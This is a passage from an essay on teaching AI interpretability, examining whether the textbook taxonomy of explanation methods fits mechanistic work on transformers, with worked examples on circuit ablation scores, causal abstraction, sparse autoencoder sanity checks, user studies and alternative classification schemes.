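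Readers should be told when an explanation leaves out the process behind a prediction, but the chapter's wording does not make this clear. Molnar writes that interpretable models often "faithfully explain how predictions were made". A few paragraphs later, he writes that ceteris paribus plots and counterfactual explanations "faithfully reflect the raw model predictions". The first phrase is about the process and the second is about outputs, but he uses "faithfully" for both without pointing out the difference.

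Whether students infer the kind of claim from the category is an empirical question that neither Molnar's definitions nor the philosophy of explanation can answer. In the *Introduction*, Molnar tells readers that the basic concepts will help them evaluate new papers, so a student may well apply the labels to a paper on attribution graphs. But the student may also ignore the labels and read how the method works.

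Without that premise, critics can still conclude that the taxonomy leaves out a distinction students need, but they would need evidence about learners to show that it misleads them. Researchers could teach the same methods to two groups of students, and teach the taxonomy to only one. They could then show both groups a gradient and an attribution graph for a network, and ask which might change if the network were replaced by another whose outputs matched the original's on every input.

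## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

A student who knows what kind of claim a method supports still has to judge whether the claim is true. Before mechanistic work on language models began, researchers checked explanations by comparing a surrogate's predictions with the model's outputs, deleting the inputs that an explanation ranked highest, and repeating an analysis on a network with random weights. None of these checks requires a table with named columns, so they may carry over to transformers better than the textbook categories do.

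### The right output by another route

An explanation can have fidelity without faithfulness, as a small network with invented numbers shows. Let s be the evidence in a text for "Paris" over "Rome". Unit A passes s on, and unit B passes on whatever A has left out:

A = s

B = max(0, s − A)

output = A + B

If s is 4, A contributes 4 and B contributes nothing. Suppose a researcher proposes that B alone is the circuit and tests this by setting A to zero. B then contributes 4, so the output is still 4, and it is likewise unchanged for every other positive s. The proposed circuit has perfect fidelity, but it is not faithful, because A produces the whole output in the intact network.

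Researchers often require more than this. According to Barez and colleagues, they commonly consider a circuit faithful if it is both sufficient, meaning it produces the behaviour when they ablate everything else, and necessary, meaning that ablating it damages the behaviour. Neither A nor B is necessary on its own, because removing either one leaves the output at 4. When A is removed, B takes over. Only A and B together pass both tests, so the tests don't show how the two differ. To see that, the researcher has to look at a normal run, in which B is zero.

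Real networks have redundant pathways, which Barez and colleagues give as one reason why strict necessity and sufficiency are hard to achieve. They estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

### Scoring a circuit by ablation

To test their indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside it with average activations. They took the averages from sentences with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". They then measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name was left:

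score = 100 × (logit difference with only the circuit intact) / (logit difference of the full model)

The circuit scored 87%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines how much such scores depend on the test. The paper calls the scores "faithfulness", but they measure the similarity of outputs, which is fidelity.

They identify six choices that a researcher has to make:

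- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or neurons
- whether to ablate components or the connections between them
- what to put in place of the original activations
- whether to ablate at every token or only at certain positions
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices. When they varied the choices for the indirect-object circuit, some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Ablating connections instead of components raised the score substantially, while ablating at every token lowered it. Wang and colleagues had defined their circuit by connections at specific positions, but the test that best matched this definition gave a median well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favored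 the correct name more strongly than the full model did.

Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Suppose the full model and the circuit have these logit differences on two prompts:

| | Full model | Circuit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 100% or 137.5% |

Dividing the averages gives 100%, but averaging the two scores gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. Miller and colleagues scored each prompt first and got substantially higher percentages. Their scores also varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably where the full model's difference was close to zero. The circuit matches the model well on average but not on many individual prompts.

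Even when a model's algorithm is known, which connections count as part of its circuit can depend on the kind of ablation used. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers that were compiled from code rather than trained. One of them calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". It has a connection that supplies only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection seems essential if its activation is set to zero, because that destroys the information about position, but irrelevant if the activation is replaced with one from another input, because nothing changes. An earlier study had taken the circuit required under zero ablation as the truth but tested search methods that replaced activations with those from other inputs, and the methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the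 circuit and to search for it, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

The replacement therefore works like the foil in a why-question. When the replacement is an average over similar sentences, researchers are asking why GPT-2 predicted "Mary" rather than "John", given that it was going to produce a name. When the replacement is zero, they are also asking why it produced a name at all. A circuit's score is informative only alongside a description of the ablation.

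### Testing the steps with causal abstraction

These scores depend only on final outputs. The causal abstraction framework, developed by Geiger and colleagues, also tests the intermediate steps. A researcher proposes an algorithm with intermediate variables and specifies which activations hold each one. The researcher then changes a variable in the algorithm and the matching activations in the network, and compares the results.

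Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that it first computes a + b and then adds c.

1. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, and it returns 6.
2. The researcher runs it on 4, 5 and 7 and saves the activations that supposedly hold a + b, which would be 9.
3. The researcher inserts these activations into the first run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should return 9 + 3 = 12.

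If the activations actually hold b + c, the inserted value is 12 and the network returns 1 + 12 = 13. The prediction fails, even though both algorithms give the same sum for all inputs.

Such a swap is activation patching with a specific prediction about the output. Researchers call it an interchange intervention and report the share of swaps in which the algorithm and the network give the same output. Causal scrubbing uses swaps that should leave the output unchanged. In the example, activations from a run with 0 and 3 could replace those from the run with 1 and 2. The output should stay at 6 because a + b is 3 in both runs.

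Causal abstraction also covers LIME. LIME's surrogate has inputs and an output but no intermediate variables, so it can be compared with the model only by changing the input. Checking LIME's fidelity is therefore a causal abstraction test without any internal steps, limited to variants of one text. This comparison is more useful than the labels "model-agnostic" and "model-specific" for deciding how far to trust an explanation, because it shows which of the explanation's steps researchers have tested.

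The test depends heavily on the mapping between variables and activations. If every variable had to match a single neuron, researchers would miss variables spread over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues therefore use gradient descent to search for suitable directions in activation space. These mappings are linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them to be.

Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved, under assumptions they consider reasonable, that without the restriction some mapping will align any neural network with any algorithm. A flexible enough mapping can compute a variable's value from whatever the activations retain about the input, and then produce replacement activations that lead to the predicted output. The mapping then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. In one experiment, such mappings reached 100% agreement on the indirect-object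 task with randomly initialised language models, which cannot do the task.

High agreement is therefore evidence only if the researcher limited the mapping in advance. Allowing only linear mappings is reasonable, but it relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which has known exceptions.

### One network, many explanations

The Rashomon effect concerns differences between equally accurate models, so an analyst explaining one particular model can mostly ignore it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Méloux and colleagues, shows that a similar problem arises within a single network.

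Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Their main example network has only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could list the possible explanations instead of searching for a good one. They did this in two ways.

In one search, the researchers looked for circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed, then for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 readings per circuit. In the other search, they started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold their variables. Both algorithms passed every interchange intervention, and together they had 159 perfect mappings, not counting those covered by a broader mapping.

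One circuit can have hundreds of readings, partly because researchers force continuous activations into logic gates. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. A researcher who counts everything above 0.3 as "on" will read the neuron as an OR gate, while one who uses a threshold of 0.7 will read it as an AND gate. Both readings fit the activations, and the number of possible readings of the circuit multiplies with each neuron. Describing the neuron as adding its inputs gives a single account that covers both readings.

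The 85 circuits have a different explanation. The criterion for a perfect circuit depends only on outputs, so a circuit that works by a backup route will pass, as unit B did. The 159 mappings are more troubling because they passed the stricter test.

The numbers grew quickly with the size of the network:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Median number of circuit readings | Median number of perfect mappings |
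|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, though this effect levelled off after four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

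None of these networks is a transformer, and XOR is far simpler than anything a language model does. The results with several gates suggest that the problem could be smaller in models that must use their capacity efficiently. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

Méloux and colleagues also discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation need only predict a model's behaviour or let people control it. Similarly, physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. For those who want a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest will suffice, since an explanation shouldn't be rejected just because it uses one more neuron than a completely different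 one. They suggest stricter rules, such as requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's states, with a causal justification for anything it leaves out.

The pragmatic view is reasonable for someone who only wants to steer a model. It is less satisfactory for someone claiming that a model runs one particular algorithm, because a rival algorithm that passes the same tests undermines that claim. Researchers can still look for an intervention for which the two algorithms predict different results, but until they find one, their evidence supports only what the algorithms have in common. Requiring explanations to be falsifiable, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi do, doesn't remove the problem, since each of the 159 mappings made predictions that could have failed.

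### Randomising the model

If an explanation reflects what a network has learned, it should change when random weights replace the trained ones. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) applied this test to saliency maps for image classifiers and found that some maps barely changed. Those maps could not have revealed much about what the networks had learned, however convincing they looked.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, adapted the test to sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into units that researchers then label. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained autoencoders on five versions of each:

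- the trained model
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- the model as it was before training
- a control with trained weights, in which every token received a new random embedding each time it occurred.

For each autoencoder, a language model labelled 100 randomly chosen units. Given texts with certain tokens marked, it then used each label to judge whether the unit was active on those tokens. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

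In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The trained and randomised versions differed more in the smallest model, where the randomised versions scored relatively low. Labels for individual units could score very high even in a fully randomised model, where one late-layer unit responded to the word "vegetables" and its label scored 0.960.

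A random network can produce such units because it still turns the same token into the same vector every time. Suppose an activation vector x is a sparse mixture of directions, with the directions in a matrix D and their strengths in z. Multiplying x by a random weight matrix W then gives another mixture with the same strengths:

x = Dz

Wx = (WD)z

The directions change, but the sparse code z doesn't, so an autoencoder can still find it. This holds exactly only for a matrix multiplication. Heap and colleagues found signs in experiments that small random networks with rectifiers may also make their inputs look sparser. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

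In later layers of the trained models, autoencoder units responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. Units in the randomised models mostly responded to only one or a few tokens. The average label score did not reflect this difference because a unit for a single word is easy to describe. The paper therefore doesn't conclude that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models.

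One participant in a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, accepted the results as valid but relayed other researchers' reply that the labelling procedure partly explains them. An example from Heap and colleagues' appendix supports this reply, because it appears to show that a label can score well without describing its unit. In a fully randomised model, a unit received the label "polite expressions of gratitude", which scored 0.946. But none of the unit's five example texts contains thanks. They share the letters "cou", in words such as "couple" and "découvrir".

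Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test counts against some explanation methods, because their explanations stayed the same when they should have changed. In Heap and colleagues' test, the explanations did change but their scores stayed the same, which counts against the scores.

### Randomising the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder. One version froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values throughout training, and another froze the encoder in the same way. A third let the decoder's directions move but kept their cosine similarity with the starting values at 0.8 or higher. The main experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google.

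| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few units | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

If these measures showed that an autoencoder had found the model's own features, the fully trained versions should have done clearly better. However, the third version is a weaker baseline than it sounds, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions normally have a similarity near 0, so such an autoencoder can learn a great deal. The fully frozen versions don't have this problem, although each still trains its other half.

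Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from known directions. Each activation combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and some directions appeared much more often than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well while missing most of the features.

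### Five dimensions of evaluation

Because different papers use different tests, Barez and colleagues propose evaluating mechanistic claims on five dimensions and reporting the results for all five, including unfavourable ones. Most of the dimensions resemble criteria used earlier to evaluate classical methods, though Barez and colleagues don't trace them to that work.

| Dimension | Question | Classical ancestor |
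|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the effects of interventions? | Deleting inputs in order of their scores |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? | Fidelity of a surrogate model |
| Stability | Do the findings survive new random seeds, settings and paraphrases? | Repeating LIME with new random samples |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Only a partial one, in changing a model's inputs |
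| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people predict or repair the model? | User studies |

The resemblance is closest for completeness. One measure of completeness is the share of variance that a reconstruction leaves unexplained, which analysts also calculate for surrogate models. Human interpretability can be tested in almost the same way for a circuit as for a bar chart. Researchers measure how much more often people correctly predict a model's behaviour with the explanation than without it.

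One measure of "attribution faithfulness" is the average gap between the score a method gives a component and the effect of ablating that component. This tests only whether scores predict the effects of interventions, which can differ from what the components do in a normal run. In the example with two units, a method that scores each unit by its contribution in a normal run correctly gives A a score of 4. But ablating A has no effect, because B takes over, so the measure assigns the method an error of 4 for A.

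Causal validity has the least precedent in classical methods. An analyst can test whether an input is necessary by removing it, but classical methods have no counterpart to swapping an intermediate variable and predicting the result. Specificity is also a stricter requirement than most input tests impose. It is a component's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and several control behaviours. If ablating a head changes the target by 3 and each of two controls by 0.5, its specificity is 3 / (3 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.75. A head that the model needs for all grammatical text would score much lower.

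Barez and colleagues include randomisation tests as baselines rather than as a separate dimension. They recommend comparing a circuit with random sets of components of the same size, and features with random directions. They concede that the complete protocol requires a lot of resources, that its thresholds may lack a theoretical basis, and that other measures may suit some purposes better.

The framework is less helpful when several explanations pass the same tests. Stability measures whether a method returns the same result when repeated, but not whether other results would have passed too. For example, a search that always returned the same one of the 85 perfect XOR circuits would be completely stable, despite the 84 alternatives.

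## What textbooks and courses teach, and what could replace the taxonomy

Students learn which questions to ask about an explanation largely from textbooks and courses. Several recent guides cover language models, but they teach the textbook taxonomy first, with examples from tabular and image data, and then treat transformers as one more kind of model. Other courses start from the transformer and hardly use the taxonomy.

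### Molnar's chapters on neural networks

The neural-network part of Molnar's third edition has five topics. In *Methods Overview*, he gives the question behind each one.

| Topic | Question |
|---|---|
| Learned features | Which features did the network learn? |
| Saliency maps | How did each pixel contribute to one prediction? |
| Concepts | Which concepts did the network learn? |
| Adversarial examples | How can someone fool the network? |
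| Influential instances | How much did one training example influence a prediction? |

A student could ask all five questions about a language model, with tokens in place of pixels. But none of them is about the steps that lead from the input to the output, which researchers try to find when they look for a circuit. Molnar is right that people have "no chance" of following the exact mapping through millions of multiplications, but Nanda and colleagues could explain their modular-addition network with one trigonometric rule instead.

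Molnar deliberately leaves out the newest methods. He explains in the *Introduction* that he covers established methods and basic concepts because nobody could keep up with everything researchers publish. This is sensible for a reference book, although the indirect-object circuit was already more than two years old when the third edition appeared.

His five questions also separate the methods better than his taxonomy does. The taxonomy puts all five topics in one model-specific category, with no subdivisions, but the questions distinguish influential instances, which concern the training data, from saliency maps, which concern the input.

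### Guides that keep the taxonomy

An online guide to interpretability for language processing has a page called *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, which repeats Molnar's three distinctions almost unchanged. The page's examples are LIME and the weights of a linear regression, and nothing on it is specific to language models.

In the *Explainable AI* slides for a course at the Politecnico di Torino, Pastor adds two questions to the usual three: how a method represents an explanation and how it derives one. Most of the examples involve loans or incomes, and text appears only as a short sentence with a score for each word. Pastor describes global explanations as showing how a model works in general, but the examples are surrogate models, partial dependence plots and permutation importance, which all summarise outputs. Students could easily conclude that a partial dependence plot and a circuit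 give the same kind of explanation.

Pastor also teaches that explaining one prediction is simpler than explaining an entire model. This is plausible for LIME, which only has to approximate the model near one data point. For transformers, explaining more predictions is not necessarily harder, since the general account of an induction head is far simpler than an attribution graph for a single prompt.

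*A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (Hsieh, Bi and colleagues, 2024) has a chapter of about 15 pages on large language models, including probing, gradients and asking the model directly. The chapter on general techniques is more than 140 pages long, and many of those pages cover attribution methods and counterfactual explanations. No heading in the book mentions circuits, activation patching or sparse autoencoders. The introduction gives feature importance as an example of an intrinsic method and SHAP as a post-hoc one. Molnar classifies permutation importance as post-hoc, so students who read both books would learn conflicting labels.

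*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a 2025 survey by Fuseini and Alhassan Mumuni, divides what Molnar calls intrinsic interpretability into two categories. It calls linear models "inherently" interpretable because they are simple, and concept-bottleneck models "ante-hoc" because they were designed to be interpretable. This distinction is useful for language models, since a transformer becomes easier to interpret only if researchers deliberately change its design.

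Authors who apply the classical terms to transformers can still misjudge what a result shows. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, introduces the distinctions and then compares three methods on DistilBERT, a small transformer that classifies sentences as positive or negative. One method, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a neutral baseline to the input. Kancharla defines faithfulness as how far the highlighted tokens "plausibly influence" the prediction, judges it by inspecting plots, and rates integrated gradients highly because it picks out words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". But people would expect those words to matter whether or not the model relied on them, which is why Pastor's slides list faithfulness and plausibility separately. One preprint cannot show that the taxonomy caused the mistake, but none of the three distinctions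 would have helped prevent it.

### Courses that start from the transformer

At the 2024 EACL conference, Mohebbi, Jumelet and colleagues gave a tutorial called *Transformer-specific Interpretability*. They began with how general methods can mislead people about transformers, then taught methods for measuring how attention mixes information between tokens and for finding circuits. The tutorial keeps the distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods but counts gradient-based methods as model-agnostic. These methods work on almost any neural network, but Molnar's definition of model-agnostic excludes them because they need more than inputs and outputs.

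ARENA, a programme that trains people for technical work in AI safety, publishes its course materials online. Learners build a transformer, look for induction heads and reproduce the indirect-object circuit. Barez and colleagues provide code notebooks that reproduce key findings from the methods they survey. They also discuss induction heads in separate case studies on feature extraction, circuits and training.

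Exercises like these teach much of what the taxonomy leaves out. A learner who patches an attention head has to choose the head, the replacement activation and the prompts, and then sees whether the output changes. But the classic exercises use unusually clean results. Most attribution graphs are less revealing, so a learner who has seen only famous circuits may expect too much.

### How people read interpretability tools

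The best-known evidence about users comes from *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), which studied data scientists using two tools. One fits a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per input feature and which textbooks call intrinsically interpretable. The other, the SHAP software package, explains a more complicated model after training.

They first observed 11 data scientists, each with one of the tools and a printed tutorial. The data came from the 1994 US census, and the models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had planted problems in the data. For example, they set the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, which made the predicted chance of a high income jump at 38. Only 4 of the 11 noticed anything suspicious about this. One saw the jump, admitted not knowing the reason, and decided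 it made sense. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Each saw plots from one tool, but for about half of them the researchers had rearranged the names of the input features so that the least important ones appeared most important. This manipulation lowered people's confidence that the model was reasonable, but did not significantly change how ready they thought it was for deployment. About two thirds of all participants rated its readiness above neutral.

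Few participants could say what the scores in the plots meant:

| Description of the score axis | Local explanations | Plots for one input feature | Global explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43% | 48.2% |
| Wrong | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48% |

Users of the GAM read the plots more accurately than users of SHAP and reported less mental effort. This seems to favour intrinsic interpretability, but the tools also differed in their plots and underlying models. Even with the GAM, many people misunderstood what they saw, so users may not understand a model that textbooks call interpretable.

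Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, compared 11 novices with 12 experts who used SHAP to explore data about passengers on the Titanic. On ten multiple-choice questions, the novices scored 80.9% and the experts 74.2%. This difference could easily be due to chance, since the groups were small and the standard deviations were about 17 points. Naqvi and colleagues attribute it to how the groups worked, as the novices looked at every plot while the experts skimmed for what they needed. The novices also tended to let the SHAP plots guide their exploration, which risked relying on them too much. A good score on reading plots is therefore weak evidence that someone knows how far to trust them.

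Teaching might help, although the evidence is mixed. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) studied ten practitioners using another explanation tool. Most successfully answered questions with it despite struggling with background concepts, and the researchers concluded that even experienced users need well-designed tutorials. But Kaur and colleagues also gave their participants tutorials, and the participants still misread the plots.

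All three studies tested tools, and none compared people who had learned the taxonomy with people who had not. Kaur and colleagues and Naqvi and colleagues used only tabular data. The studies show that people confidently misread explanations, so a label could plausibly mislead students too, but they do not show that "local" or "post-hoc" misleads them.

### A trial of the taxonomy

A randomised trial could test whether the taxonomy misleads students. Researchers would teach the same methods to three groups:

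- One group would learn only the methods and see additional examples, so that every group gets the same teaching time.
- Another would also learn the textbook taxonomy.
- A third would instead learn to ask what each result explains and how someone could test it.

The test would use pairs of small networks with identical outputs and different internals, such as the two that both return 2x. Students would see a method's result on one network and say whether the method could give a different result on the other. Researchers can calculate the correct answers. To be fair to the taxonomy, the test should also include questions the taxonomy ought to help with, such as whether a method works on a model that returns only text.

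If the students who learned the taxonomy did worse than those who learned only the methods, the taxonomy would have misled them. If these two groups did equally well and the third group did better, the taxonomy would only have left out something useful.

Such a trial would be feasible at a large university. If scores varied as much as in Naqvi and colleagues' study, about 45 students per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 10 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. Students should take the test under supervision. Naqvi and colleagues had to discard their first round of recruitment because most participants knew much less than their questionnaire scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study.

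One trial would test only one set of teaching materials. A teacher who warned students that the labels don't describe a model's internal process might prevent the mistake altogether.

### Søgaard's review and his replacement

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to the textbook taxonomy. Søgaard designed his after finding fault with all ten taxonomies he reviewed. He objects to individual distinctions, but his main complaint is that many taxonomies mix answers to different questions. For instance, one divides explanations into examples, attributions, rules and "hidden semantics". The first three are forms an explanation can take, but hidden semantics is the part of the model that someone wants to explain. Another sorts methods into attention-based explanations, rule discovery and summarisation, so a method that derives rules from attention weights belongs in two categories.

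These problems may partly explain why the surveys classified four of the six methods they had in common inconsistently. For example, most surveys call LIME local, but one calls it both local and global. Six methods are a small sample, and surveys that define their terms differently can disagree without either being wrong. Even then, the inconsistency is a problem for students who meet the same word in two surveys.

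Søgaard replaces the distinctions with two questions about a method's procedure: does it fit any parameters to a sample (his definition of "global"), and does it use a backward pass? In a forward pass, the model calculates its output from the input. A backward pass starts at the output and works back through the layers, as training does to calculate gradients.

| | Forward passes only | Includes a backward pass |
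|---|---|---|
| Local (fits no parameters) | Reading attention weights | Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation |
| Global (fits parameters to a sample) | Probes, pruning attention heads | Gradient-based weight pruning |

He also organises his textbook *Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021) around this scheme.

The scheme's main advantage is that it supports conclusions about entire classes of methods. A global method fits a function to a sample, so by standard learning theory it can match its target only up to some expected error, and only on inputs that resemble the sample. The same limits apply to the transcoders behind attribution graphs, which didn't exist when Søgaard wrote.

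Some of his other conclusions have not held up as well. He observed that local methods with a backward pass always return scores for the input, and that only forward methods analyse individual layers locally. He presented both as empirical patterns, but attribution patching is a counterexample to both because it uses gradients to score components inside the model.

The scheme can also separate methods that belong together, such as ordinary patching and attribution patching, which estimate the same effect. Suppose the output is three times an activation a, and patching raises a from 1 to 2. The output then rises by 3. Attribution patching gets the same answer by multiplying the gradient, 3, by the change in a, 1. If the output were a nonlinear function of a, this would be an approximation. The scheme puts the two methods in different categories because attribution patching uses a gradient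 and ordinary patching uses only forward passes. It groups ordinary patching with reading attention weights, which involves no intervention.

### Sorting by intervention, unit and stage

More recent schemes come from mechanistic interpretability and classify methods by their relation to the model's internals.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) classifies methods along four axes: whether a method only observes the model or intervenes on it, whether researchers apply it after training or build it into training, how much of the model it examines, and whether its account is partial or comprehensive. Unlike Søgaard's scheme, the first axis separates attention weights from activation patching. It should not be used to rank evidence, however, because researchers can read an attention head's weights and establish, without intervening, that the head copies tokens.

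Their locality axis runs from single neurons to the entire model. This makes sense for research on internals, but it gives "local" yet another meaning for students who have learned that it refers to a single prediction. An attribution graph is local in the sense those students learned, because it explains a single prediction, but it examines units across most of the model.

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller et al., 2024) classifies methods by the unit on which researchers intervene, such as a layer, an attention head, a neuron or a direction in activation space. It calls this unit a mediator because part of the input's effect on the output passes through it. Choosing a unit involves a trade-off. Researchers can test each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, but a head may serve several unrelated functions. A direction may correspond more closely to one concept, but there are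 infinitely many directions, so researchers need a search method, which can introduce errors. The scheme prompts students to ask whether the chosen unit is sensible. It is less useful for LIME, which has no internal unit, and it does not classify findings by how many inputs they apply to.

Sharkey and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide reverse engineering into three successive stages, in which researchers decompose a network into parts, describe what the parts do, and validate the descriptions. A sparse autoencoder belongs to the first stage, the labels for its units to the second, and interventions or new predictions to the third. Students can see from this scheme that a sparse autoencoder alone is not an explanation. The unit labeled "polite expressions of gratitude" in a random network had gone through only the first two stages.

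The sequence fits research that starts from the network's parts. Probing starts instead from a concept, which the researcher chooses and then looks for in the activations. Sharkey and colleagues therefore discuss probing as a separate approach. The sequence also leaves out scope, meaning whether researchers validated a description on one prompt or on thousands.

### Four families of evidence

Barez and colleagues place mechanistic interpretability in a broader landscape, arranged by the evidence that methods provide.

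| Family | What it can show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural, such as benchmarks | What the model does on the tested inputs | Does not reveal the internal computation |
| Input attribution, such as SHAP | Which inputs influence an output | Does not show how the model uses them |
| Concept-based, such as probes | What information the activations contain | Correlational unless researchers intervene |
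| Mechanistic, such as circuits | How internal computations produce behaviour | Expensive and often incomplete |

This scheme rightly separates a saliency map from an attribution graph on the grounds that only the graph describes steps inside the model. It also includes benchmarks, which are common in work on language models but which Molnar's taxonomy has no category for. Barez and colleagues use the landscape to advise readers on when mechanistic work is worth the extra effort. For example, behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a dangerous capability, but they cannot verify that it lacks one. Verifying this would be hard with mechanistic methods too, since an incomplete account of the model could miss the part that matters.

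The boundaries between the families are less clear than they look in the table, and a method's family can depend on what someone does with its result. Barez and colleagues count sparse autoencoders as mechanistic, although training one does not establish a causal claim. A probe can also become mechanistic once a researcher uses it to intervene on the model.

The textbook taxonomy would call both concept-bottleneck models and sparse transformers intrinsically interpretable, but the two are restricted in different ways. In a concept-bottleneck model, people choose in advance which concepts the internal variables represent. A sparse transformer has a restricted structure but learns its own features. Barez and colleagues argue that structural restrictions suit safety work better, because nobody can list unknown failures in advance.

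### Six methods classified twice

None of these schemes covers everything a student needs to know about a result. A teacher could combine their useful parts into four questions: what does the method explain, in which units, over which inputs, and how can someone test the result? The table below gives the answers for six methods. The textbook labels follow Molnar's earlier edition, because the third edition does not classify model-specific methods as local or global.

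| Method | Textbook labels | What it explains | Units | Inputs | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Post-hoc, local, agnostic | How the output depends on the input | Words | Variants of one text | Compare the surrogate with the model on new variants |
| Gradient of a logit | Post-hoc, local, specific | How the output depends on the input | Token embeddings | One text | Make a small change and measure its effect |
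| Linear probe | Post-hoc, global, specific | What information a layer contains | A direction | Texts like the labelled ones | Measure accuracy on new texts, then intervene on the direction |
| Sparse autoencoder | Post-hoc, global, specific | Which internal features a layer may represent | Autoencoder units | Texts like the training sample | Retrain with a new seed, then intervene on the units |
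| Activation patching | Post-hoc, local, specific | Whether a component causes a difference in output | Attention heads, for example | A pair of prompts | Repeat the patch on other pairs |
| Attribution graph | Post-hoc, local, specific | Which steps lead to an output | Transcoder units | One prompt | Inhibit or swap the units in the original model |

"Post-hoc" appears in every row, so it does not distinguish these methods. The gradient, activation patching and the attribution graph have identical labels but explain different things. LIME and the gradient both describe how the output depends on the input, yet they have different labels.

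A student can also use a row to judge how strong a claim a result supports. In the invented example about capitals, patching one head closed six points of the eight-point gap between the France and Italy prompts. Under the row for activation patching, this result supports the claim that, for this pair of prompts, the head's output at the last position causes much of the difference. To claim that the head stores the capitals of countries, a researcher would need many more countries and a test that separates storing a capital from passing on information about the country.

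The four questions are harder to answer than the textbook ones. A student can label an attribution graph "local" by counting prompts, but must understand transcoders to say what the graph explains. Experts may also disagree about the answer, as they do about whether a transcoder's units correspond to anything in the original model.

Unlike the distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods, the questions don't cover what access to the model a method needs. A teacher would have to add a question about this, because someone who can reach a model only through a chatbot cannot use the last five methods. Replacing the taxonomy with the questions would help less in a course that uses only tables, because the units are always columns with known meanings.
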